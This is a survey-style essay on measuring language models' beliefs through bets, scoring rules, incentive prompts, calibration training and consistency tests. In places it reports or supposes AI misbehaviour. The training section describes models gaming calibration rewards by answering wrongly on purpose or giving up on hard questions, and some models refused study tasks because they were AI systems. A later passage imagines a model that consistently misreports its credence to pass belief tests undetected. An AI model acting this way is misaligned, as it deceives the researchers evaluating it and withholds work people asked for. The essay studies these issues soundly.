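Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, gave three versions of ChatGPT a task that an earlier experiment had given to 22 students. One urn holds two light balls and one dark ball, and another holds one light and two dark. A die decides which urn the experimenter uses, and the participant sees up to four draws from it, with the experimenter replacing the ball each time. The participant then reports the chance that it was the first urn. If both urns are equally likely and the only draw is a dark ball, the right answer is

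$$\frac{\frac12\cdot\frac13}{\frac12\cdot\frac13+\frac12\cdot\frac23} = \frac13$$

The prompt described BDM with an imaginary prize of $1,000 and asked for the number that would maximise the chance of winning it. Mu and colleagues varied the temperature to imitate differences between people. In the table, "efficiency" is the chance of picking the right urn on the basis of the reports, as a percentage of the best possible chance:

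| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 75.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Reports on the correct side of 50% | 58.1% | 84.0% | 98.2% | 87.4% |
| Variation in reports explained by the correct probabilities | 0.7% | 41.8% | 88.0% | 63.5% |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was already more accurate than the students. However, every model in this comparison received the BDM instructions, so the results can't show whether the mechanism made reports more honest. Mu and colleagues kept the instructions to match the human experiment and were unsure whether models had any incentive to misreport. The prompt also contained everything needed to calculate the answer, so an accurate report shows that the model can apply Bayes' rule. This is weaker evidence of a credence than a stable report about an event in the world would be.

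In a related task, the models had to name the more likely of two cages, and their written reasoning shows that their choices can contradict their probabilities for reasons that have little to do with belief. In one response, GPT-4o correctly calculated the chance of cage A as 2612736/4200459, about 62%, and then chose cage B. In a hand-checked sample, it chose wrongly in 7 of the 17 responses that left the probability as a fraction like this. Of 76 responses with decimals from GPT-4 and GPT-4o together, only 1 ended in a choice that contradicted the calculation. Experimenters who compare a model's probabilities with its choices should therefore ask for decimals.

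Other economics experiments on models have handled incentives inconsistently. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 published studies. Four described hypothetical payments in their prompts, six did not, and two did so for some tasks only. In some studies, models refused to take part because they were AI systems, and only four studies reported how many answers were invalid. If a model refuses bets more often than requests for a probability, leaving out the refusals could make its choices look more consistent than they are.

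Wang and colleagues also tested how format affects a series of 25 decisions about dividing a budget. Putting all 25 in one prompt, instead of asking them one at a time in a continuing conversation, made the choices of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, less consistent. Replacing open answers with multiple choice had the same effect. Putting the decisions in one prompt did not affect GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. An experimenter should therefore avoid showing small models a whole price list at once. Asking for each row in a new context also prevents the model from copying answers between rows.

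### Comparing the methods

Matching probabilities are usually the best choice for testing whether a model's bets follow its credence. They need more queries, but each query is a simple choice, and inconsistent answers are easy to spot. If the experimenter only needs to know whether the credence is above a decision threshold, one comparison at that threshold is enough. BDM and the binarized rule are better suited to large sets of questions, once the experimenter has checked, using events with stated chances, that the instructions don't distort the model's reports.

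The table gives the number of queries for one event, without repetitions. Every method assumes that the model responds to the promised payment, which the experimenter has to test separately, and that the payment is worth the same whether or not E occurs.

| Method | Further assumption | Queries | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rule | The agent values money linearly | 1 | Risk aversion moves reports toward 50% |
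| Binarized scoring rule | The agent maximises its overall chance of winning | 1 | Seeing the chances of winning encourages hedging toward 50% |
| BDM | The agent maximises its overall chance of winning | 1 | The agent misunderstands the random draw, and small errors cost it almost nothing |
| Matching probabilities | The agent treats known and unknown chances alike | 9 for steps of ten percentage points, or 7 by halving for steps of less than one | The agent switches more than once, or a dislike of unknown odds lowers the result |
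| One comparison at the threshold | The agent treats known and unknown chances alike | 1 | One careless choice gives the wrong answer |

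## Checking whether the stakes matter to the model

BDM and the binarized rule give an agent a reason to report honestly only if it wants the prize. GPT-4o reported accurately in Mu and colleagues' experiment even though nobody would pay the $1,000 in the prompt, so something other than the money must have made it accurate.

### Instructions, promises and training rewards

Some prompts describe a payoff and tell the model to maximise it, as Pal and colleagues did with an imaginary 100 dollars. The model's choice then shows which bet it thinks is best for someone with that goal. The choice can reveal a credence even if the model wants nothing, just as a broker who invests a client's money reveals her own view of the market. Following the instruction can replace wanting the payoff, because either makes the choice depend on the gains and losses in the prompt.

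In other prompts, the experimenter promises a consequence outside the conversation, such as a donation or extra computing power. If the model believes the promise, its choice may reveal a preference of its own. But suppose the experimenter promises to donate to a hospital for every right answer and also tells the model to give as many right answers as possible. The model will behave the same way whether it prefers that the hospital receive the money or merely follows instructions. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter has to drop the instruction or make it conflict with the promise.

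A training reward can shape a model's choices even if the model doesn't know about it. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The model's later choices reflect the habits that training produced, which can persist when no reward is on offer.

### Removing or multiplying the payment

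Economists pay participants partly so that they know what the participants want. Wang, Yao and colleagues suspected that payment would matter little to models, which may have no utility function of their own and so no motive to misreport. They tested this with an investment task. In each of 25 rounds, a model divided 100 points between two assets with different returns. Only one asset paid in each round, and each was equally likely to be it. In the usual prompt, they told the model that its payoff would be based on one randomly chosen round.

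The researchers scored each set of choices on a rationality index that equals 1 when some utility function could explain all of them. Removing the payment lowered GPT-4o's index by 0.004, from 1.000, and did not substantially change the index for the other three models.

However, the index is a poor detector of indifference to money. A model that puts every point on the better asset scores 1, and so does a model that always balances the two payoffs. A model could therefore switch from one policy to the other when the payment was removed, and its score would not change. The paid and unpaid prompts also differed in wording. In the investment task, the paid prompt was for solutions that "maximize your payoff", while the unpaid prompt was for solutions "that you like most".

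Wang, Yao and colleagues also multiplied the returns. This had a clear effect on Qwen2.5 7B, both in the investment task and in a task where it divided points between itself and another player:

| Returns | Index, investing | Index, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| 10 times | 0.932 | 0.991 |
| 100 times | 0.899 | 0.968 |
| 1,000 times | 0.802 | 0.935 |

If the money had mattered to Qwen, higher stakes would probably have made it more careful. A more likely explanation is that a small model handles large numbers badly. The experimenter could test this by restating a return of 0.80 dollars as 80 cents, which makes the number larger without changing the stake.

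### Tokens that buy something

An experiment in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* added consequences to a gamble while keeping the amounts and odds the same. Nine models chose between a guaranteed number of tokens and a 50/50 gamble between two other amounts that averaged 10 tokens. In the baseline prompts, the tokens bought nothing. In others, more tokens meant extra GPU cores (processing units for running AI models) for the model or another AI, or stronger steering of the model's future responses towards helpful behaviour. When the model chose for a human, each token was worth 10 dollars.

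Eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these consequences. Of 42 usable comparisons with the baseline, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards the sure amount. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not respond to GPU cores or steering, but when a person stood to receive money, it would accept 0.67 fewer sure tokens in place of the gamble. Claude Opus 5 became more cautious when GPU cores or steering were at stake. Money for a person had no reliable effect on it, perhaps because it was already cautious with a person's tokens.

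Describing a consequence can therefore change a model's choices, but not necessarily because the GPU cores matter to the model. It may have learned from human writing that people take fewer risks when the stakes are real. It may also treat the first few cores as more useful than later ones, since the prompt gave no exchange rate for them.

GPT-5.6 did not respond to any of the consequences, which is just as hard to interpret. It stayed close to risk-neutral, always favouring the higher expected number of tokens. An agent that wanted as many GPU cores as possible would have done the same.

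### Paying for effort

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested whether models work better for money. They gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a grid and solving small sudokus. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each of five prompts:

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
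|---|---|
| No mention of payment | 68.5% |
| States that there is no payment | 68.1% |
| Offers $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |
| Tells the model it is a human participant, no payment | 68.6% |
| Tells the model it is a human participant, $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |

Belotti and colleagues conclude that models have no effort to adjust, because mentioning money doesn't alter the computation that each query sets off. A simpler explanation is that all five prompts asked the model to solve each task "as accurately as possible". A model that follows this instruction is already answering as accurately as it can, so the offer of 50 cents can't improve its answers. Four of the tasks also left little room for improvement, since the models were right at least 90% of the time. The claim about computation is also too strong, because a reasoning model can vary how much it writes before it answers.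 A better test would remove the instruction to be accurate and compare the length of the reasoning with and without pay.

### Preferences that don't motivate

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found out what each model preferred and then offered it as a prize. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or enacting different policies. The researchers fitted a utility scale to each model's choices, and these scales predicted 94% of the held-out choices.

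The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, a model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

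| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, since 51.2% is within the margin of error around 50%. The models did better in response to appeals to effort, so an incentive could have improved their performance in this experiment, unlike in the paid-effort one.

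The result is only a limited problem for betting tests, because a bet is a choice between outcomes. That makes it more like the paired choices, where the models were consistent, than like writing an essay. But the result is evidence against assuming that a model will think harder about a probability just because it ranks the prize highly.

### Scoring rules as training rewards

Developers can use a scoring rule to change the model itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions and state its confidence q in each answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

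$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

This is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

At p = 0.7, stating 70% earns an average of 0.49, while claiming certainty earns 0.40. The average score for stating p is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

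Damani and colleagues compared this model with one rewarded only for right answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.37 for the model trained only on correctness and 0.03 for the model trained with the Brier term. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the gaps were 0.46 and 0.21, so the improvement only partly carried over.

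The same reward can be written as a collection of bets. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show how to build such rewards from bets at every threshold t between 0 and 1. Each bet gains 1 if the answer is right and loses t/(1−t) if it is wrong, and stating a confidence of q means accepting every bet with a threshold below q. If the bet at threshold t has a weight of 2(1−t), the total payoffs are

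$$\begin{aligned} \text{right: } & \int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \\ \text{wrong: } & -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2 \end{aligned}$$

These are exactly Damani and colleagues' rewards for right and wrong answers.

Without the point for a right answer, the model has the same incentive to answer wrongly on purpose as in Pęski and Stewart's multiple-choice test. When Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the negative Brier score alone, its accuracy on easy mathematics problems was 0.03%, against 95.4% when they rewarded only correctness. Doubling the Brier term can cause a milder version of the problem. The expected reward for an honest attempt becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half, so the model scores higher by giving up on hard questions. On the hardest questions in a version of HotpotQA with missing information, accuracy was 9.6% with the doubled term and 21.0% with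 a reward for correctness alone.

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training only the model's confidence, not its answers. They describe the training as a betting game in which higher confidence is a larger bet. The reward is ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's confidence. On trivia questions, this reduced the calibration error of Llama 3 8B from 0.346 to 0.023 and left its accuracy at 63%. The trained model was also much better calibrated on medical exam questions, but no better on commonsense ones.

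Forecasting adds a further difficulty because each event happens only once. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can encourage reasoning that rationalises the outcome. If an event with a 10% chance happens, training reinforces whatever reasoning made it seem likely.

A model trained with such rewards may report its confidence well whether the prompt promises $1,000 or nothing, because it learned the habit in training. Good reports are therefore not evidence that it wants the money. They also don't guarantee that the model uses the reported confidence when it chooses. In Sun and colleagues' hail task, training a small model to state better probabilities barely improved the decisions it made in separate contexts.

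### No preference, or no belief in the offer

If a larger prize makes no difference to the model's choices, the model may not care about the prize, or it may recognise a test and expect no payment. Let d be its credence that the experimenter will pay and u the value it gives to the prize. The offer is then worth d × u, which is zero if either factor is zero, so changing the size of the prize can't show which factor is zero. The experimenter could ask the model how likely payment is, but the answer would be another stated probability, and it would be unclear whether it reflects the model's credence.

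Partial disbelief is less of a problem for bets than it seems. If the model doubts gains and losses equally, accepting a bet has an expected utility of

$$d\,[\,p\,g-(1-p)\,l\,]$$

and the decision threshold is still l/(g+l). A model with a credence of 0.7 in rain should accept the 2-to-1 bet even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the bet is real. But the expected gain falls from 1.1 points to 0.011, so a slight dislike of gambling, or a habit of picking the first option, could decide the matter.

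The models may not have believed the offer of 50 cents in the paid-effort experiment, which would explain why it had no effect, but the instruction to be accurate explains this equally well. Disbelief explains Zhou and Ackerman's result less well, because harmful causes made the writing worse in the same kind of competition, so the models didn't ignore everything the sponsor promised. This favours the view that the models' rankings of outcomes don't motivate their writing. The evidence isn't decisive, because training may have made models respond badly to any mention of a harmful cause, whether or not they believe the sponsor exists.

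Models do seem to have some preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, a consequence that is harder to doubt. In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. With lengths matched across tasks, most models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed a larger difference. These are stable tendencies to choose some tasks over others, whether or not the models feel anything about the work.

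An experimenter could settle bets within the conversation by giving the model a short or a long task. Suppose a model reliably chooses to convert 10 temperatures rather than 160. After it answers a trivia question, the experimenter can use the method of matching probabilities, letting the model choose between getting the short task if its answer is right and getting the short task with a known 70% chance. If the model loses the bet it chose, it has to do the long task. Playing several rounds in one conversation would also show the model that the experimenter keeps to the deal.

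## Testing reported beliefs without assuming what the model wants

Even when the stakes are real, an experimenter may misjudge how much they matter to the model. Sun and colleagues avoided this by telling the model how bad each kind of error was. Two other methods do not assume what the model prefers. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues derive conditions that a reported belief must meet whatever the model's preferences are. Smolin and Wilder look for a single hidden number for each case that predicts all of a model's answers about it.

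### An agent that chooses well but not perfectly

Yamin and colleagues start with a near-rational agent, one that usually makes good choices but sometimes slips. It has a belief b, which gives a probability b(θ) to each possible outcome θ, and a utility u(a,θ) for taking action a when the outcome is θ. The agent takes each action with a certain chance, and its chances q are the ones that maximise expected utility minus a cost:

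$$q(b) = \arg\max_{\lambda}\left[\sum_a \lambda_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,u(a,\theta) - C(\lambda)\right]$$

Here λ is any probability distribution over the available actions, and C is the penalty for choosing precisely. If C is zero, the agent always takes the best action. With one common choice of C, an agent accepts a bet with expected utility E with probability 1/(1 + e^(−E)). Suppose the bet gains 2 units of utility if it rains and loses 1 otherwise. An agent with a credence of 0.7 in rain then accepts 75% of the time, and one with a credence of 0.4 accepts 55% of the time. Both should always accept, but the first agent mistakenly declines less often because it has more to lose by declining.

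The experimenter doesn't need to know u or C. The test assumes only that the facts of a case affect the agent's choice through its belief alone.

### What the action may not reveal

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them turn out to have it. In separate contexts, the model also decides whether to diagnose each patient:

| Model's decision | Patients | Patients with the disease | Share with the disease |
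|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Rule out | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| All patients reported at 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The reports are perfectly calibrated, but the decisions contain information that the reports lack. Someone who predicts the disease from the reports alone gets a Brier score of 0.21, and someone who also knows the decisions can get 0.15. If the model had believed 30% for every patient, about 12 of the 40 diagnosed patients and 18 of the other 60 would have had the disease, and knowing the decisions would not have improved the predictions.

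This condition, called conditional independence, requires the action to be unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same report. It holds whatever the agent's preferences are. A cautious doctor diagnoses more of the patients she gives a 30% chance of being sick than a relaxed doctor does, but neither can tell who is sick within a group they consider equally likely to be sick. Yamin and colleagues show that the condition also holds for an agent with loss aversion and distorted decision weights, as long as both operate only on its belief. A violation therefore can't be explained by an ordinary dislike of risk.

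### Choices that rise with the report

The other condition is monotonicity. If a doctor can only diagnose a disease or rule it out, and diagnosing makes more sense when the disease is present, the chance of a diagnosis must not fall as the reported probability of the disease rises.

With more than two actions, the experimenter needs to know which ones suit the disease best. Let d be how much better an action turns out when the patient has the disease than when the patient doesn't:

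$$d_a = u(a,1) - u(a,0)$$

If a false alarm costs 1, a missed case 3 and a deferral 0.4, then d is 1 for diagnosing, −3 for ruling out and 0 for deferring. For a near-rational agent, the average of d over its choices,

$$m(p) = \sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$$

can't fall as p rises. To see why, take two beliefs p and p′, with p′ the higher. At p the agent prefers its own mix of actions to the mix it chooses at p′, and at p′ it has the opposite preference. Adding the two inequalities cancels the cost C and leaves

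$$(p'-p)\,[m(p')-m(p)] \ge 0$$

Because the experimenter doesn't know the model's utilities, a program searches for any values of d under which m never falls. The model fails the test only if the program finds none. The search excludes the case where d is the same for every action, because any pattern of choices would then pass, including the indifferent monk's.

A report that is the agent's belief must meet both conditions. Together the conditions are also sufficient, in the sense that some near-rational agent who believed the reports would have produced the same data. If independence holds, the probabilities of each action given each report fully describe how reports, actions and outcomes are related. If monotonicity also holds, there are utilities and a cost C for which exactly those probabilities are optimal. Further analysis of the same reports, actions and outcomes could then not rule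 out that the reports are beliefs.

### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the conditions to diagnoses of structural heart disease, diabetes, fever and infant colic. The heart and diabetes cases came from real records, and an expert in paediatric medicine built the probability models for the other two. The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, repeating each case five times. The decision prompts mentioned no costs. The researchers asked each model whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to, and they counted a model as deferring if it said it couldn't decide.

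Independence failed in all 16 combinations of task and model setting, but by very different amounts. Yamin and colleagues measured how much better they could predict a model's action from the report and the outcome together than from the report alone. Averaged over the four tasks, the improvement was about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6% for Llama and DeepSeek-R1, and 12% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

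Some of this failure may be noise in the reports. The theory allows a near-rational agent to make mistakes when it chooses, but assumes that it reports its belief exactly. Suppose a model's credence is 0.2 for some patients and 0.4 for others, and noise makes it report 0.3 for a few of each. Among the patients reported at 0.3, those for whom the credence is 0.4 will have the disease more often and get a diagnosis more often, so the action will predict the outcome even though the report and the diagnosis come from the same belief. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same prompt for the same patient, the reports varied substantially, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

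The strength of the dependence also varies with the measure. On a measure that compares each answer with its nearest neighbours, Llama on the infant-crying task showed the strongest dependence of all 16 combinations. But knowing the outcome improved predictions of Llama's action on that task by only 0.6%, which is within the margin of error. The nearest-neighbour measure may overstate the dependence because the five repetitions of a case share an outcome and often have similar reports. An answer's nearest neighbours are therefore often answers about the same patient, so a few patients can make actions and outcomes look linked by chance.

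Yamin and colleagues also adjusted the reports to match the observed frequencies, to check whether poor calibration caused the dependence. The dependence remained, as one would expect. Changing every 30% report to 40% makes the reports more accurate if 40% of those patients are sick, but it leaves the same patients grouped together, and the model's decisions still differ among them.

Monotonicity held up much better. Choices strictly followed the reports in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only one showed a violation. When Yamin and colleagues compared the actions two at a time, most of the violations involved deferring. Llama on diabetes was the only combination with violations between diagnosing and ruling out, and GPT-5 with high reasoning had none for any pair of actions. Deferring is hard to interpret because it suits middling probabilities, and because a model may defer for reasons unrelated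 to the probability, such as a trained reluctance to give medical advice.

### Reports under a scoring rule

If a model has a settled belief, its report shouldn't depend on how it expects to be scored, provided the scoring rule is proper. To test this, Yamin and colleagues told the models that their reports would be scored by squared error. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's reports no more than repeating the same prompt did. Llama's reports typically changed by 0.22, more than twice their usual variation. Yamin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which more than half of the human participants failed a similar test.

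In a different prompt, the stated score was the absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. If a model's credence is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.3. To minimise its expected error, a model should therefore have moved its reports to 0 or 1, but GPT-5 with high reasoning moved them by only 0.06. Both prompts also included a request for the model's "best probability estimate", and GPT-5 evidently followed that request and ignored the incentive. Its steady reports under squared error are therefore good evidence of stability, but not evidence that the scoring rule encouraged honesty.

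Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning had a larger effect, typically moving reports by 0.14 for GPT-5 at either level of reasoning and 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1. Adding such an instruction to the forecasting prompt but not the betting prompt could create a mismatch between a model's reported beliefs and its bets.

### Coherence is a separate matter

A model could act on its reports even if they didn't form a consistent set of probabilities. Yamin and colleagues tested consistency by splitting a question into parts. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% chance of being obese, and puts the chance of diabetes at 50% if the patient is obese and 20% if not. Its overall probability of diabetes should be

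$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

If it reports 25% when asked directly, its answers are off by 7 percentage points.

The models' answers were typically much further off than those of a statistical program trained on the true probabilities, and no model was best on every task. Models whose decisions better matched their reports did not reliably do better on these tasks. Incoherent probabilities can also expose an agent to a guaranteed loss across several bets, even if it acts faithfully on each probability.

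### One hidden number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder allow for noise by treating a model's stated probability and its decisions as imperfect readings of its degree of belief about a case, a hidden number z between 0 and 1. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on kidney patients, Werewolf players and social science experiments. Each model gave sixteen answers per case: a numerical probability, two judgements on five-point scales and thirteen yes-or-no decisions.

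The statistical model has one equation for the stated probability r and another for each decision j:

$$\begin{aligned} r &\sim \text{Beta}\big(z\varphi,\,(1-z)\varphi\big) \\ \ln\frac{P(a_j=1)}{1-P(a_j=1)} &= \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j>0 \end{aligned}$$

The first equation makes the stated probability equal to z on average, with less scatter when φ is larger. In the second, the chance of acting rises with z. The number β_j sets how sharply it rises, and α_j and β_j together fix the point at which the model acts half the time. Consider two models that both switch at 20%, one with a β_j of 3 and the other with 0.5:

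| Hidden belief z | Chance of acting, β_j = 3 | Chance of acting, β_j = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 57% |

Smolin and Wilder estimate α_j and β_j from the data separately for each decision, so they don't have to assume what the model's utilities are. If a model assigns a very low utility to missing a case, it will have a low switching point. The restriction that β_j is positive serves the same purpose as monotonicity does for Yamin and colleagues.

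The strong models' scores of 80 to 95% measure concordance. For a screening decision, Smolin and Wilder took every pair of patients in which the model screened one and not the other, and counted how often the prediction was higher for the screened patient.

For those models, a single stated probability was almost as good a guide as all the other answers together. Smolin and Wilder compared how far each raised concordance above 0.5, the level expected from guessing. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the gain from the full set of answers. If the full set gives a concordance of 0.90, for example, 90% of the gain would put the stated probability at 0.86. The stated probability was a much poorer guide for the weak models, whose actions were also less consistent with each other.

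Smolin and Wilder compared statistical models with one and two hidden numbers for all 27 combinations of language model and domain. If one internal state produced the forecasts and another produced the decisions, the two-number model should have predicted the answers better. The accuracy was nearly identical.

They also repeated Yamin and colleagues' independence check, using the hidden number in place of a single report. For highly capable models, the remaining link between decisions and outcomes averaged less than 5% of the outcome's base rate. This supports the idea that noisy reports caused part of the earlier failures. But the two checks used different models and tasks, and the hidden number was determined partly by the decisions themselves, which makes a small remaining link easier to achieve.

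A case counted only if all sixteen answers were in the right format. This kept almost every case for GPT-5.6 but only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. Models may be less consistent on the excluded cases, so the results could overstate how consistent the weaker models are.

### Twelve matched decisions

A model with high concordance puts cases in the right order, but it may still act at the wrong probability. Smolin and Wilder could check this too for twelve of the thirteen decisions, which were four bets and two equivalent rewordings of each. They compared the threshold in each prompt with the belief at which the model switched.

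GPT-5.6 Terra's switching points were the closest to the instructed ones and changed little with the wording. Those of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off. The weaker models were reluctant to bet, possibly because the prompt asked whether they would recommend accepting a bet that a patient had kidney disease, which is an odd thing to recommend even at good odds.

Strong models may be this steady only when the prompt spells out the payoffs. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested seven models on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each prompt gave either the chance of a good outcome, such as 60%, or the chance of not getting it, 40%. The models could recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain". Changing the wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of comparisons overall. The rate was 33.4% for GPT-5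 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The probability was in the prompt, so these changes are hard to explain by a difference in belief. They were also mostly small. "Uncertain" was one of the two answers in 98.1% of them, and the models switched between yes and no in only 0.63% of all comparisons. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the prompt described the chance of success to "no" when it described the chance of failure. Because the prompts didn't include how much the user stood to gain or lose, many decisions had no clearly best answer, and the wording could change the answer of a model near its threshold. In Smolin and Wilder's equations, that would appear as a different α_j for each wording, with the same belief. An experimenter inferring a credence from such a decision should state the payoffs and give the chances of both success and failure.

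### Reading the belief from inside the model

Both methods infer a belief from what the model writes. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated it from a model's internal activity instead. They had gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, move through a small maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity to predict its position and whether it had the key, and took the probes' probabilities as its belief. Like the other two groups, they did not assume what the model wanted. They inferred the value it gave to each position from its moves.

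Their belief–action gap is the expected value the model loses by making its actual move instead of the best one given the decoded belief. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. But the decoded belief was less precise after reasoning. The probes identified the model's exact position in new situations 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% of the time afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

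The inferred values are a weak point because they predicted the model's moves in new situations only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after it, when guessing among the four possible moves would be right 25% of the time. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the drop in the gap may come from the difference in fitted values. The full maze was in the prompt at every step, so an imprecise probe may mean only that information about the model's position had moved elsewhere in the network, not that the model had become unsure of it.

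A few failures are easier to interpret because they don't depend on the fitted values. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

### What a pass leaves open

A model that misreports consistently can pass both of Yamin and colleagues' conditions. Suppose it diagnoses a disease whenever its credence is above 50%, but always reports half its credence. It reports 30% for a patient it considers 60% likely to be ill. The reports still contain all the information in its credences, and the model still diagnoses the patients with higher reports. To an observer, the model will seem to believe its reports and to diagnose whenever the probability is above 25%, as if a missed case were three times as bad as a false alarm.

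Smolin and Wilder tie their hidden number to the stated probability, so halving the stated probabilities would halve that number too, and the model would still put the cases in the same order. But their matched decisions could expose the distortion. A model instructed to screen every patient whose probability is at least 20% would, if it used its real credence, start screening patients for whom it reports only 10%. To escape detection, it would have to use the false probabilities in its decisions as well, and comparing its reports with its choices could not then distinguish it from a model that believed them.

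The hidden number may also be something other than a probability. A general sense of how ill a patient looks could put patients in the right order for every question about kidney disease. GPT-5.6 Terra's switching points are evidence against this, because a vague impression of illness wouldn't be enough to tell whether a patient's probability was above 10% or above 20%. The weaker models' switching points moved with the wording, so those models may still be relying on such an impression.

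Choices can be predictable without coming from a belief. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), models chose between two drugs, policies or software packages that the prompt rated low, medium or high on four attributes. A simple formula that added up the differences between the ratings predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. When the models named the attribute that had mattered most, their answer matched the formula's only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatch may be due to the formula, since it mispredicted about a fifth of the choices and two attributes can matter almost equally. Still, the models seem to have followed stable priorities that they could only partly report.

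Predicting choices in one format is therefore weak evidence of belief. Smolin and Wilder's evidence is stronger because the same number had to account for forecasts, bets and screening decisions, and because their predictions also held for wordings and subjects that the statistical model had not seen. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, argues that some standard of rationality is unavoidable here, since sufficiently strange beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour. These tests require only that a model be more inclined to act on something when it considers it more likely.

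Direct betting tests are much more demanding, which helps explain why Pal and colleagues' models did so badly on them. A model that consistently bets too little, or needs better odds than it should, scores worse on every bet but can still rank cases correctly. Pal and colleagues also used older models and showed them a market price only when they bet. Their questions were about future events, whereas a model in the medical experiments could read the same patient's details before each answer. Running both kinds of test on the same current models and questions would help locate the problem. If the bets missed their ideal size but rose and fell with the stated probabilities at a fixed price, the problem would be in how the models turn beliefs into stakes.

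### A belief of the model or of one conversation

Wilder lists three things that a model's belief could belong to: the bare model, the model with a particular system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), and the model with a whole conversation in its context. The choice matters because the same model's reasoning can lead to a 60% chance of kidney disease in one conversation and a 30% chance in another.

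*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses a similar choice for minds in general. On one view, a single "helpful assistant" mind is present in all of a model's simultaneous conversations. That mind could hold contradictory beliefs, because different conversations contain different information. On another view, each of the assistant's conversations has its own mind. The 60% and the 30% would then belong to two minds with the same training, and neither mind would be contradicting itself.

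Smolin and Wilder's results fall between these views. The reasoning before a model's report accounted for about half of the variation in its reports on a case. For example, if all the reports on a patient have a standard deviation of 0.10, those that follow the same reasoning have a standard deviation of about 0.07. But reports that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict decisions that followed another, so the conversations had something in common. Part of that is the shared description of the patient, and part is presumably what the model learned in training.

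A model's view can also change while it reasons. Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. The probability it gave to its eventual move rose from 0.35 early on to 0.92 by the last quarter. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. If an experimenter asks for a probability before the model reasons, the answer may therefore differ from the probability behind its choice, even within a single conversation.

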